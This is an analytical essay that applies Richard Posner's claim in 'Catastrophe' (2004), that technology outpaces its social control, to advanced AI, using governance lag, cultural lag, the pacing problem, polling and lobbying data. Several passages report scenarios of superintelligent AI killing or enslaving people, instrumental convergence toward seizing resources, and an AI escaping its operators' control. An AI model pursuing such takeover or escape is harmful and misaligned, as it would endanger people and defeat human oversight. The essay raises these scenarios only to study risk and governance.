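# Posner's Claim That Technology Outpaces Its Social Control, Applied to Advanced AI

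## Posner's book and its claim about technology

Richard Posner was a legal scholar and a judge on the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit when he published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. He argued that science and technology advance faster than law and other institutions learn to control them, and that the risk of a disaster big enough to end civilization grows as a result. He was thinking mostly of germs, particle accelerators and greenhouse gases, and wrote comparatively little about artificial intelligence (AI).

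Posner made his name in law and economics, the school that judges legal rules by their costs and benefits. In *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser credited him with nearly forty books and more citations than any other legal scholar of the twentieth century. Muehlhauser then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, recalled Posner's admission that he writes to draw accusations and not to persuade. According to Rosen (2004), in *Risky Business*, Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* prompted this book. In the novel, humanity dies out in a world of bioterrorism and runaway technology.

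Posner uses "catastrophic risk" to mean a risk of low or unknown probability whose worst case could end advanced civilization, humanity or all life on earth. Stone doubted that even the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people, would qualify. The book has four chapters, which St. Cyr (2006) outlined for lawyers in the *Natural Resources Journal*. They cover what the risks are, why so little is being done about them, how cost-benefit analysis can help, and what reforms might reduce them.

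### Four classes of risk and four cases

Posner separates natural catastrophes from man-made ones on page 21 and splits the man-made ones into three groups. He works through one case from each of the four resulting classes.

| Class | Case he works through | Other risks he mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Asteroid impact | Pandemics, volcanoes, earthquakes |
| Scientific accident | Particle-accelerator disaster | Self-replicating nanomachines, superintelligent robots |
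| Unintended by-product of human activity | Climate change | Loss of species, ozone depletion |
| Deliberate attack | Bioterrorism | Nuclear attack, cyberterrorism |

Asteroids are the best understood of the four, because astronomers can count the objects and geologists can date the craters. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review for economists, puts the frequency of impacts by ten-kilometre objects at one every 50 to 100 million years. Such an impact would kill most or all people through fire, shock, tsunamis and several years of blocked sunlight.

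A much stranger case is the particle accelerator that Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island switched on in 2000 to smash heavy atomic nuclei together. Some physicists had wondered whether the debris might regroup into a "strangelet", a compressed lump of matter that converts whatever it touches into more of itself. If the process never stopped, the earth would shrink to a sphere about a hundred metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely, and Parson noted that later work had strengthened the theoretical case that it cannot happen.

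Posner worries about a sudden jump in climate but is fairly relaxed about slow warming, which he expects cheaper clean technology to deal with. In a later chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), he points to an episode about 11,000 years ago when, by his account, temperatures rose some 14 degrees Fahrenheit in roughly a decade. His bioterrorism argument centers on gene splicing, which might let someone turn a milder virus such as monkeypox into something deadlier than smallpox.

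Posner included asteroids, which are not caused by human technology, because he thought it arbitrary to study natural and man-made disasters separately when the analysis (how likely they are, how bad they would be, and what prevention would cost) is nearly the same. As a result, the book contains two complaints that are easy to confuse. One is that people neglect huge, improbable disasters, and asteroids are a good example. The other is that technology is outpacing the means of controlling it, and only the three man-made classes can be evidence of that.

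### The claim itself

Social control of technology covers every means by which a society steers a technology, including law, regulation, liability, treaties, professional norms, public funding and public pressure. Posner claims that the power of science and technology to cause catastrophe is growing faster than this control, so the danger rises with time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff summarizes the claim in his review, *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), writing that more and more people can exploit increasingly powerful technology "without an equivalent growth in societal controls". Posner himself writes that the risks "are growing, probably rapidly".

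Posner supports the technological half of his claim at the start of his second chapter, *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*. Between 1980 and 2000, employment in science and engineering in the United States grew by 4.9 percent a year, more than four times as fast as employment overall. At that rate, the scientific workforce became about 2.6 times as large over the twenty years. Posner calls the figure "a clue", which is about right, because it measures how many people are doing research but not how fast they discover things or how many of the discoveries are dangerous.

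Posner's other argument is stronger. He writes that nuclear and biological weapons are becoming cheaper and require less skill to use, which brings them within reach of "small nations, terrorist gangs, and even individual psychopaths". This would be a problem even if research slowed down, because a treaty among a few governments does much less to restrain a weapon that a clever graduate student can build than one that only those governments can build. In a passage that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz quoted in The New York Review of Books in March 2005, Posner wrote that the "headlong rush of science and technology" had made a handful of terrorists potentially more dangerous than an enemy nation, and he used this to defend wartime-style limits on civil liberties.

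Posner supports the other half of his claim, that control is slow, more with criticism than with measurement. His fourth chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, argues that the law is "making little contribution" to controlling these dangers and that the social sciences, apart from the economics of global warming, do little better. He attributes the law's small contribution partly to lawyers' discomfort with science. He contrasts these lawyers with antitrust lawyers, who are mostly not economists but have learned enough economics to run a sophisticated body of law tolerably well. He found no comparable competence in physics or biology. At the time, no one had worked out what share of the federal research budget, about $120 billion a year, went to protection against catastrophe.

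One of Posner's own figures is evidence against the view that social control is always slow. Federal spending on defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism rose from $571 million in 2002, including a supplement, to more than $2 billion in 2003. Budgets, at least, can grow very fast once an attack has frightened a government. But money is only one instrument of control, and it does not follow that inspection, treaties or laboratory rules kept up.

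Reviewers generally liked the book's warning more than its execution. Parson found the facts and ideas "nearly all half-baked at best", though he accepted that each of the four risks deserved more thought and effort than it was getting. Geertz compared the book to a lawyer's brief, in which another argument is available if one fails. Fischhoff raised the most useful objection, asking how anybody can know that society is doing too little about some of these risks and too much about others if nobody knows how big they are.

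That question weakens Posner's view about how much to spend more than his claim about direction. We can have good reason to think a danger is rising without knowing its size. For example, if ten times as many people can make a pathogen and nothing else has changed, the danger is greater. But detection, vaccines and policing also improve with technology, and Posner's claim holds only if they improve more slowly than the threat grows. His workforce figure cannot settle whether they do, because some of the additional scientists are working on vaccines.

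### A "modest comfort"

Posner's fourth chapter opens by repeating that risk is growing because science and technology are advancing "at breakneck speed". He calls this "a source of modest comfort", and admits that the conclusion is odd. He reasons that nobody knows the total risk of disaster today, but that it will certainly be greater several decades from now. The most terrifying dangers therefore lie ahead, and society has time to prepare for them. "But we must begin," he adds, and he does not think the job can be left to scientists.

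The inference is weaker than it looks, because a risk that will be larger in 2040 need not have been small in 2004, and Posner has just conceded that nobody knows the present level. It is stronger for dangers that depend on inventions nobody has yet made, such as superintelligent robots, than for asteroids, which could strike in any year. Posner seems to have recognized this problem, since in the 2008 chapter he warns that catastrophes "can strike at any time" and rejects the idea that a richer future can safely be left to deal with them.

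The speed of science also weakens Posner's argument, because faster progress brings the distant dangers closer and so reduces the reassurance it was supposed to provide. It is still sensible to think that people have some time before those dangers arrive, but its length is unknown and its value depends on how they use it.

### What Posner wrote about AI

Posner lists AI among the scientific accidents, alongside particle accelerators and nanotechnology. He writes that robots with human intelligence may arrive "decades, not centuries, hence", and robots with greater intelligence soon after. He takes the second prediction from the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who held that a computer that reaches the human level will "necessarily roar past it". People might then be in the position of chimpanzees today, at the mercy of a more intelligent species with little use for them.

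Posner writes that a robot's power to destroy "does not depend on its being conscious", and that robots could turn on their makers simply because somebody programmed them carelessly. In a line that Rosen quoted with some scepticism, he says superintelligent robots "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", with mind control to prevent revolt, as in *The Matrix*. He observes that technology causes scientific accidents and that slowing it down "may therefore be the right response", but this is a tentative suggestion about such accidents in general, not a worked-out plan for AI.

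These passages interested Muehlhauser because Posner seemed to have reached his conclusions on his own. The dominant line of thought about dangerous AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Posner appeared to know neither of them, nor earlier writers such as the mathematician I. J. Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, Posner had read only Kurzweil, yet much of his analysis agreed with theirs. An outsider's arrival at the same worry is some evidence that the worry is sound, though perhaps not much, since Posner had Kurzweil's book to start from and Muehlhauser was writing for MIRI.

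Posner differs from Bostrom and Yudkowsky on why the machines would be dangerous. He fears robots that become self-aware, reconsider their goals and decline to be "bossed around by a dumber species". Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect no rebellion but argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a sufficiently powerful AI would tend to take whatever it could use, including what people need to stay alive. Very different final goals would thus lead to the same intermediate ones, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence.

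The difference matters for control because engineers can hope to detect a machine turning away from the goal its makers gave it. A machine that keeps pursuing that goal would give no such warning, and it could be just as deadly. Posner's remark about consciousness points to this second danger, and he might have dropped the rebellion scenario had he followed it up.

Posner did not follow this up. Muehlhauser wrote that Posner discusses AI "at some length", which is fair by the standards of legal scholars in 2004, but other readers had the opposite impression. Parson listed superintelligent machines among the risks that Posner quickly dismisses because they would need decades of scientific advance to become real threats. In *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, Peter (2005) regretted how little attention AI got and guessed that this was because an expert in law and economics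 has little to offer on an engineering problem that better laws are unlikely to solve. The guess may be right about Posner's motives, but it is weaker as an argument, because law also helps determine whether anyone must solve the engineering problem before selling the product.

For the accelerator, Posner estimated the probability of disaster, put a price on human extinction and judged whether the experiment was worth running. He did none of this for AI. His 2008 chapter returns to asteroids, bioterrorism, the accelerator and the climate but omits AI, although Bostrom was one of the editors. Applying Posner's claim to advanced AI therefore extends it beyond anything he worked out. The extension is natural, since his stated reason for moving on from AI was that the machines were far away, and that reason holds only while they remain so.

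Twenty-two years later, in December 2026, general-purpose AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved mathematics problems that had been open for decades. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

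## What it means for technology to outpace its control

Posner claims that technology's power to do harm is growing faster than society's control over it. People who say that technology is outpacing control often mean something weaker or much stronger than this, and evidence for one version may be useless for another.

At its weakest, the claim is only that control arrives late. A company sells a harmful product, people get hurt, and years later a law makes the product safer. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article reviewing some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, gives cars as an example: "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", and cleaned them up afterwards. If Posner had meant only this, his claim would be true but fairly uninteresting, because every danger might still come under control eventually.

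A stronger version of the claim is that control arrives late by a growing margin. This is closest to what Posner wrote, and it is harder to support. It requires a series of delays, measured in the same way, in which the recent ones are longer or more harmful than the older ones. A single law that came very late is not evidence of this trend.

History counts against the stronger claim, which some people make, that control never catches up with technology. The UCLA article argues that industrial democracies have largely caught up with the pollution they create, and judges the race between economic expansion and cleaner technology to be nearly even. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reviews economic models that point the same way. In these models, people gain less from extra income as they grow richer, so they spend more of it on staying alive. Clancy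 finds some support for this in the rising share of research money that goes to health, and in the sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with safety and environmental rules. More spending doesn't guarantee more protection, but these trends are hard to reconcile with the claim that control never catches up. However, the historical record could not include a case where control failed to catch up with a technology that ended civilization, because nobody would be left to record it.

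### Why a constant delay can matter more over time

If a capability doubles every D years and control takes L years to arrive, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before control arrives. The table gives this factor for L = 4 and uses 16 times the capability's present level as the threshold for danger. All the figures are illustrative.

| Capability doubles every | Growth before control arrives | Time until the dangerous level | Control begun today arrives |
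|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4-fold | 8 years | 4 years early |
| 1 year | 16-fold | 4 years | Just in time |
| 6 months | 256-fold | 2 years | 2 years late |

The legislature takes equally long to act in every row, so the problem can get worse even if government passes laws as quickly as it used to. To limit growth to four-fold, control has to arrive within two doubling times, which is one year in the bottom row.

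Rules can fall short by a growing amount even when the doubling time stays the same. Suppose, for the top row, that officials write each rule for the capability of the day and that it takes effect four years later. A rule written for level 1 takes effect when capability has reached level 4. The next, written for level 4, takes effect at level 16, and the one after that, written for level 16, takes effect at level 64. The ratio is always four, but the shortfall grows from 3 to 12 to 48. Whether the ratio or the shortfall matters more depends on the harm. For a pollutant, where each extra tonne does about as much damage as the last, the shortfall is the better guide.

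The formula oversimplifies capability, which is not a single number and can grow without a matching rise in danger. A chess program could become 256 times stronger without threatening anyone. The formula also assumes that rules become outdated as the technology improves. That is true of a list of banned devices, but not of a rule that makes sellers pay for whatever damage their products do, since it covers new products without being updated.

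### Four dates

L looks simple in the formula, but its value depends on when one starts and stops the clock. Four dates are worth keeping apart:

- **First working capability:** somebody shows that the technology can do the dangerous thing.
- **First credible public warning:** people with relevant knowledge say openly that it is dangerous, and give reasons.
- **First binding rule:** a law, regulation, treaty or order that someone can enforce takes effect.
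- **First evidence that the rule works:** the harm falls, or inspectors find that people comply.

Governance lag is the time between when a technology becomes able to do serious harm and when working control is in place. For Posner's purposes, it has to be measured from the capability, because the danger exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Measuring from the first warning would be fairer to governments, since nobody can regulate a danger that nobody has noticed. Ending the measurement at the binding rule would make governments look faster than they were, since a law can go unenforced for years.

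The choice of dates can change the measured lag by decades. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn tried to measure how late the United States was in adopting workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers more or less automatically, without a lawsuit. He judged that the country needed such laws by some point between 1850 and 1870, when railways and factories had multiplied, and that it had them by about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. Ogburn had no accident statistics for the early years, so he applied a death rate from 1913 to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870. This gave him an estimate of 3,500 deaths that year, which he thought was plenty to justify a law.

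The four dates also support several other estimates of the lag in this episode. Germany adopted compensation in 1884, which could reasonably count as the public warning. The first lasting American state laws took effect around 1911, which makes the delay 27 years. Evidence that the laws worked came later. In a group of iron and steel plants, accidents became about half as frequent between 1912 and 1917, though Ogburn accepted that the laws were not the only cause. Counting from 1850 to 1917 gives 67 years. Anyone who claims that lags are growing has to measure each one between the same two kinds of event, or the trend may come from the choice of dates.

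The starting date is especially hard to set for advanced AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists artificial intelligence among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many activities with different risks. There is no single year in which AI became able to do serious harm. It makes more sense to date each ability separately, such as the ability to give useful help to someone making a pathogen, and to ask how long it took to control that ability.

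### Four related ideas

Ogburn's measurement was a test of a broader theory called cultural lag. He thought that tools, machines and factories usually change first, and that the laws, customs and institutions adapted to them fit badly until they change too. His examples include property taxes that missed stocks and bonds, and the Hopi of Arizona, who went on living at the top of steep mesas some fifty years after the danger of raids had passed. People lost money, comfort and sometimes their lives because of these lags, but society survived them all and adapted. Ogburn did expect lags to pile up as invention sped up, and he thought a revolution might then clear them away all at once. Posner worries about disasters that would leave no one alive to adapt.

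Critics have attacked the theory of cultural lag. Osborne's thesis, *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finds it neither scientifically nor theoretically sound, partly because of selective bias and problems with measurement and causal explanation. The charge of selective bias applies to Posner's claim too, since anyone who looks only at cases where law came late will conclude that law lags behind technology. Ogburn was more careful than some who borrowed the phrase. He worked through only one case in full, and he admitted that in many others the lag was a matter of argument and opinion.

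The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, traced the problem to the size of the earth. Human habits and reaction times fix how long most activities take, he argued, so faster machines had mainly let people act on a larger scale in the same time. Industry and states spread over ever larger areas, and the extra room absorbed the strains. By 1955 that room was running out, leaving technology to advance in a world that was "undersized and underorganized". Von Neumann also feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weapons might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. This fear closely resembles Posner's, except that it concerns countermeasures rather than law. But their diagnoses differ, because faster lawmaking would not relieve a shortage of space.

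David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma concerns what people know about a technology while they can still change it. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know what the harms are and can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, other technologies have come to depend on it and "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in the petrol.

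Collingridge's dilemma does not depend on speed, since a technology that took a century to spread could be just as hard to change when its harms were discovered. A technology can also outpace control when its harms are well understood. People already know what an engineered smallpox would do, so Posner's concern is whether anything stops a terrorist from making one.

The "pacing problem" is the idea closest to Posner's claim. It comes from *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection of work by lawyers, ethicists and engineers. In his chapter, Gary Marchant argues that computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. In terms of the formula, D has held steady while L has risen, which is enough to make the exponent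 larger. Peter French goes further in the foreword and predicts that the lag, if society allows it to increase, will itself grow exponentially until law and ethics look like antiques. That claim is much stronger than Marchant's, and slower courts and agencies are not enough to establish it.

Marchant and his colleagues also include a wider range of cases than Posner does. An out-of-date privacy rule is an example of the pacing problem, even though it causes no deaths. For Posner, such cases are at most indirect evidence. They suggest that social control is slow in general, and so may be slow when it matters most.

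### The argument in steps

Posner never laid out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

1. Dangerous capability grows quickly.
2. Society builds control through slower processes.
3. Serious harm can therefore fall in the gap, after the capability arrives and before control does.
4. Some of that harm is irreversible, so any lesson from it comes too late.
5. Therefore society must build control ahead of the danger, or slow the technology down.

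People usually argue about premises 1 and 2, but on their own these show only that control comes late. Premise 4 gives the argument most of its force. Societies normally learn to control a technology by suffering from it for a while, which works tolerably well when the suffering is limited. *Social Control of Technological Risks* likewise counts control that lags and then catches up as a success only if nature can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

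Clancy compares the benefits of faster science with the harm it would do by bringing engineered pandemics closer. If civilization is sure to survive, the benefits outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers add less than roughly 0.15 percent a year to mortality, and the best forecasts he could find were well below that. Once he includes disasters that end civilization, the answer is much less clear, because it depends on how much the long-run future is worth and on whose forecasts to believe. Subject-matter experts put the annual risk of extinction 140 times higher than "superforecasters", people with a proven record of predicting nearer events. In this model, then, even very bad pandemics justify holding science back only if civilization might not recover from them.

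Irreversible harm also undermines the remedies that von Neumann and Collingridge preferred. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, an online post, reprints von Neumann's answer that the remaining safeguard is a series of "small, correct decisions", made day by day or year by year. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Both policies make sense if people can survive the first big mistake. Collingridge's might still help before that mistake, by steering people away from projects they could not reverse.

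The step from the four premises to the conclusion assumes that the irreversible harm is likely enough and bad enough to justify the burden of preventing it, which none of the premises establishes. It also assumes that people can build controls before the danger arrives, but if Collingridge is right, they will not yet know what they are trying to control.

Croy responds that prediction comes in degrees. Nobody in 1908 could foresee the car's effects, but in 1990 people could predict quite a lot about the electric car's. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere in between, and that even Collingridge's advice requires some ability to predict, because correctable designs cost money and a developer has to judge how much correctability is worth paying for. This seems right, but it helps the argument more for some dangers than for others. A government can roughly imagine the effects of an engineered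 virus and prepare for them. The effects of a machine more intelligent than its makers are harder to foresee, closer to those of the car in 1908.

The other half of the conclusion is slowing technology down, which von Neumann thought hopeless. In a passage Clancy quotes, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to "separate the lions from the lambs", and that secrecy about military science gains perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that several years might matter a great deal if AI is about to transform society. Half a decade is also longer than the four years control takes in the table.

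### Is the lag only a metaphor?

Legal scholars often object that the picture of law "lagging" behind technology is too loose to test. It treats the two as runners in a race, and French's foreword describes legal institutions as "stalled at the starting blocks". One problem with this picture is that some existing law usually applies to a new technology. Laws against fraud and killing do not specify a tool, so they cover new inventions as well as old ones.

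Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar who contributed a chapter to the book by Marchant and colleagues, asks when a new technology needs special rules. People tend to propose them when there is pressure for a new law, when it is unclear how existing law applies, or when existing law may apply in a way that its makers did not intend. Only some of these situations involve a real gap in the law. Special rules may also cover too little, add a second legal regime to administer, favour a narrow group, or assume a state of technology that soon passes. Bennett Moses concludes that the choice should be made carefully, case by case. So the absence of an "AI law" in a country does not show that AI there is out of control.

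A deeper form of the objection is that technology does not run ahead of society at all, because society decides what people build. Von Neumann wrote that even modest technological changes "profoundly transform political and social relationships", as if the influence went one way. In *Small Is Powerful*, Sarewitz and Woodhouse describe society influencing technology. They write that the mechanical cotton picker may have been inevitable, but that it spread quickly because plantation owners feared the civil rights movement and welcomed a replacement for the labour they exploited. In the encyclopedia article *Cultural Lag*, Briggle and Mitcham add that "catching up" involves a series of decisions about what a good life and a good society would be, and so is not a simple technical matter.

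All of this can be true without refuting Posner. His claim requires only that the people who want to build a technology can usually act sooner than the people who want to restrain it. Machines need not develop by themselves, and it makes no difference to a technology's victims whether its makers followed some inner logic of engineering or the wishes of their investors. The cotton picker is a good example. Planters steered that technology very effectively, and the field workers whose jobs it took had little say. The objection does rule out the idea that the gap is a law of nature, since if social choices open the gap, they can also narrow it.

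Ogburn's factories are a hard case both for those who think existing law closes the gap and for those who think it doesn't. Negligence law was centuries old when the machines arrived, and it covered them from the start. If the lag is measured only until the first binding rule applies, there was none. But in the decades around 1840, courts in England and the United States developed defences that made the law nearly useless to workers. An employer owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been at all careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's fault. Even in the first decade of the twentieth century, after New York had amended its law in workers' favour, insurers there paid on only about one in eight reported injuries.

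The objectors are right that there was law, and the courts were changing it, mostly to the employers' benefit. But working control was still missing for decades, and that is what governance lag measures. Liability also pays only after the harm, a weakness that matters more for Posner's disasters than for factory accidents. It can still deter a company that expects to be sued, but it is a much weaker deterrent for one whose worst accident would cost far more than the company is worth, or would leave nobody to sue.

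Sometimes the rule comes before the technology it controls. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new industrial process still gives off familiar pollutants, because innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table". A limit on sulphur emissions can therefore apply to a kind of factory invented after the limit was written. According to the article, most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation concerned risks whose mechanism people already understood.

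An early rule can also become outdated. The same article notes that researchers easily worked around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research because the wording did not keep up with the technique. Marchant gives the odder example of the US Congress, which tied its clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard even though the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, the requirements no longer made sense. The sulphur limit, by contrast, lasts because it restricts the harmful substance itself, which stays the same however people produce it.

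A narrower version of Posner's claim fits these cases. Control is most likely to fall behind when a technology does harm in a new way, or when existing law acts only after harm that nobody can repair. The UCLA article similarly suggests that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than the novelty of the technology. By that standard, much of what people fear from advanced AI is not especially new. If someone uses AI to write fraudulent letters, for example, a court can still punish the person who sent them. But an AI system that escaped its operators' control would be doing harm in a new way, and a lawsuit afterwards would be poor protection.

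## Why control falls behind

Posner gives his reasons for slow control in the second chapter of his book and returns to them in his 2008 chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic. There he asks why governments had done so little to prepare for the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. He thinks a warning system, some public education and better emergency services would have saved many of the people who died, probably for less than the expected loss from tsunamis. But no technology caused the tsunami, so his answer explains the neglect of risks in general. The same causes support his claim about technology only if they get worse as technology advances, or matter more when it advances quickly.

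### Short terms

A politician who ignores a rare danger will probably have left office before it strikes. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 63 percent over a century, 9.6 percent over ten years ("just a shade under 10%", as Posner puts it), and only 3.9 percent over a president's four-year term. A president who skips the precautions therefore has about a 96 percent chance of finishing the term without a disaster. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers had put the yearly chance of a flood like the one in New Orleans in 2005 at 0.33 percent, which is almost 10 percent over thirty years but only 1.3 percent over four.

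Control can fall behind technology even if nobody is foolish. St. Cyr explains that Posner treats politicians as sellers of policy and voters as buyers who give votes in exchange. A politician therefore gains little from a policy whose benefits will probably appear under a successor.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is reasonable for tsunamis but not for advanced AI. Suppose instead that the chance of an AI disaster is 0.1 percent this year and doubles annually. A president taking office now would face a total risk of about 1.5 percent over four years. If no disaster occurred in that time, the next president would face about 22 percent. These figures are invented, but whenever a risk climbs steeply, the official with the most time to prepare has the least personal reason to do so.

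Politicians' short terms explain less about why control falls behind on harms that voters already notice, because a politician can win or lose votes over those harms within a single term. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and found that 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them. Among those with jobs, 41 percent were at least somewhat worried that they would lose work to AI.

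*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a September poll in which 67 percent of American adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either major party had an advantage on the issue. In Posner's terms, voters who want tighter control are unhappy buyers who see no better seller, which weakens the pressure on politicians even when the danger is close.

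### Limited attention

Because officials have many things to attend to, Posner expects them to have "a high threshold of attention" and to ignore risks that fall below it. His favourite example is NASA, which spent about $4 million a year, or 0.04 percent of its budget of more than $10 billion, on mapping dangerous asteroids. The structure of government makes this worse, because the White House office that checks American regulations by cost-benefit analysis mostly reacts to what agencies send it and has little say over which dangers they take up.

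Posner thinks the public rations its attention too. *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks* complains that race relations, same-sex marriage, the federal deficit and drug addiction all got more attention than the possibility of extinction. In a talk summarized in RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), he spoke of an "imagination cost", meaning that some hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously" until they see the results.

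Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risks, was uneasy about this part of the book because Posner's conclusions often differed from his own reading of the research, and because Posner gave strong and weak sources about the same weight. But others support the basic idea. In a lecture described in CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Jonathan Wiener argued that societies can learn from experience to protect a shared resource, such as a fishery, but tend to misperceive and mismanage catastrophes that are too rare to learn from.

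Polls suggest that AI is no longer a neglected subject, at least in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, reports that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. In the September poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, the figures were 64 and 8 percent. A separate Pew survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021.

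Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

People can easily tell a pollster that they are concerned, and none of these answers shows how they would rank AI against grocery prices. Still, the answers are far from what Posner's account would predict. One reason may be that people know AI as a product, even if its worst case is unfamiliar, whereas few have any experience with asteroids. About half of American adults now use chatbots. Familiarity doesn't seem to reassure them. Younger people use chatbots much more, yet 48 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society,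 compared with 37 percent of those over 50.

People could still focus on the wrong part of the problem. An official who spends the week on data centers and electricity bills has worked on AI but done nothing about loss of control. This neglect is narrower than the kind Posner described, and polls about AI as a whole cannot detect it.

### False alarms

Posner argues that scientists who predict disaster too confidently make the public less likely to heed the next warning. His example is the astronomer Carl Sagan, who spoke on television in January 1991 about what would follow if Saddam Hussein set fire to oil fields during the Gulf War. Sagan compared the likely effects to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which left North America and western Europe without a summer and caused widespread crop failures. The wells burned for months, and no such cooling followed. "After enough false prophecies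 of doom, people stop paying attention," Posner writes, as quoted by Stone. Failed predictions also encourage what Posner calls an "optimistic backlash", in which critics of the doomsayers insist that disaster cannot happen.

If this effect were strong for AI, public concern should have fallen during years of warnings, but it rose by 15 percentage points between 2021 and 2026. This is only weak evidence against Posner, because most predictions of an AI catastrophe give no date and so cannot yet have failed as Sagan's did. Forecasts that name a year carry more risk, because if several such years pass without a catastrophe, people may start to discount even the sound warnings.

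### Reasons to play danger down

People who make their living from a technology have reasons to keep quiet about its dangers. St. Cyr summarizes Posner's view that talk of catastrophe can slow a field and damage careers, so innovators hesitate to disclose risks that seem improbable. Politicians have similar reasons, since criticizing the nuclear power industry, for example, may cost them campaign money.

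The accelerator at Brookhaven illustrates the problem. The laboratory's director commissioned a committee of physicists to study whether the machine might destroy the earth. They concluded that the risk was slight, but they did not weigh it against the benefits of the research. They may well have been right, yet the arrangement left the judgment to people whose field stood to gain from going ahead.

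Posner is less consistent about scientists' motives than this suggests. He also accepts the charge that climate scientists exaggerate warming to win research money, which Parson calls nonsense. Parson points out that a scientist who only wanted grants would argue that the danger was still too uncertain to act on and needed more study. If self-interest can explain both silence and exaggeration, it can't predict which will occur, and one has to look at what people in a given field do.

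Many AI developers warn about the dangers of their own technology. Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. This makes it hard to argue that the industry has hidden the danger from the public. But a company can admit the danger in general and still fight a particular law, and the companies are spending heavily on politics.

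Most of the recent growth in lobbying comes from the newer companies. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, gives federal figures for the first half of 2026. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. Google and Microsoft spent more, about $6.5 million and $5 million, but their spending was roughly the same as in earlier years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter. Meta still spent more in the third quarter than OpenAI or Anthropic had spent in six months, at $5.9 million according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

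Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That is about thirty times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. The recipients include super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, and groups that do not disclose their donors. The donors are following a model that the cryptocurrency industry developed to resist regulation.

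These totals don't show what the money was for, and a company that wants stricter rules also has to pay lobbyists. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) gives better evidence of purpose. It describes how super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are spending to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. This spending fits Posner's point about nuclear power and campaign funds much better than his point about secretive scientists.

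Cause and effect are harder to establish. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links a jump in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of regulation. If companies spend more because they expect laws soon, rising lobbying is partly a sign that control is approaching. Lobbying could still delay or weaken that control, but how much can't be determined from the spending figures alone.

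### Lawyers and private expertise

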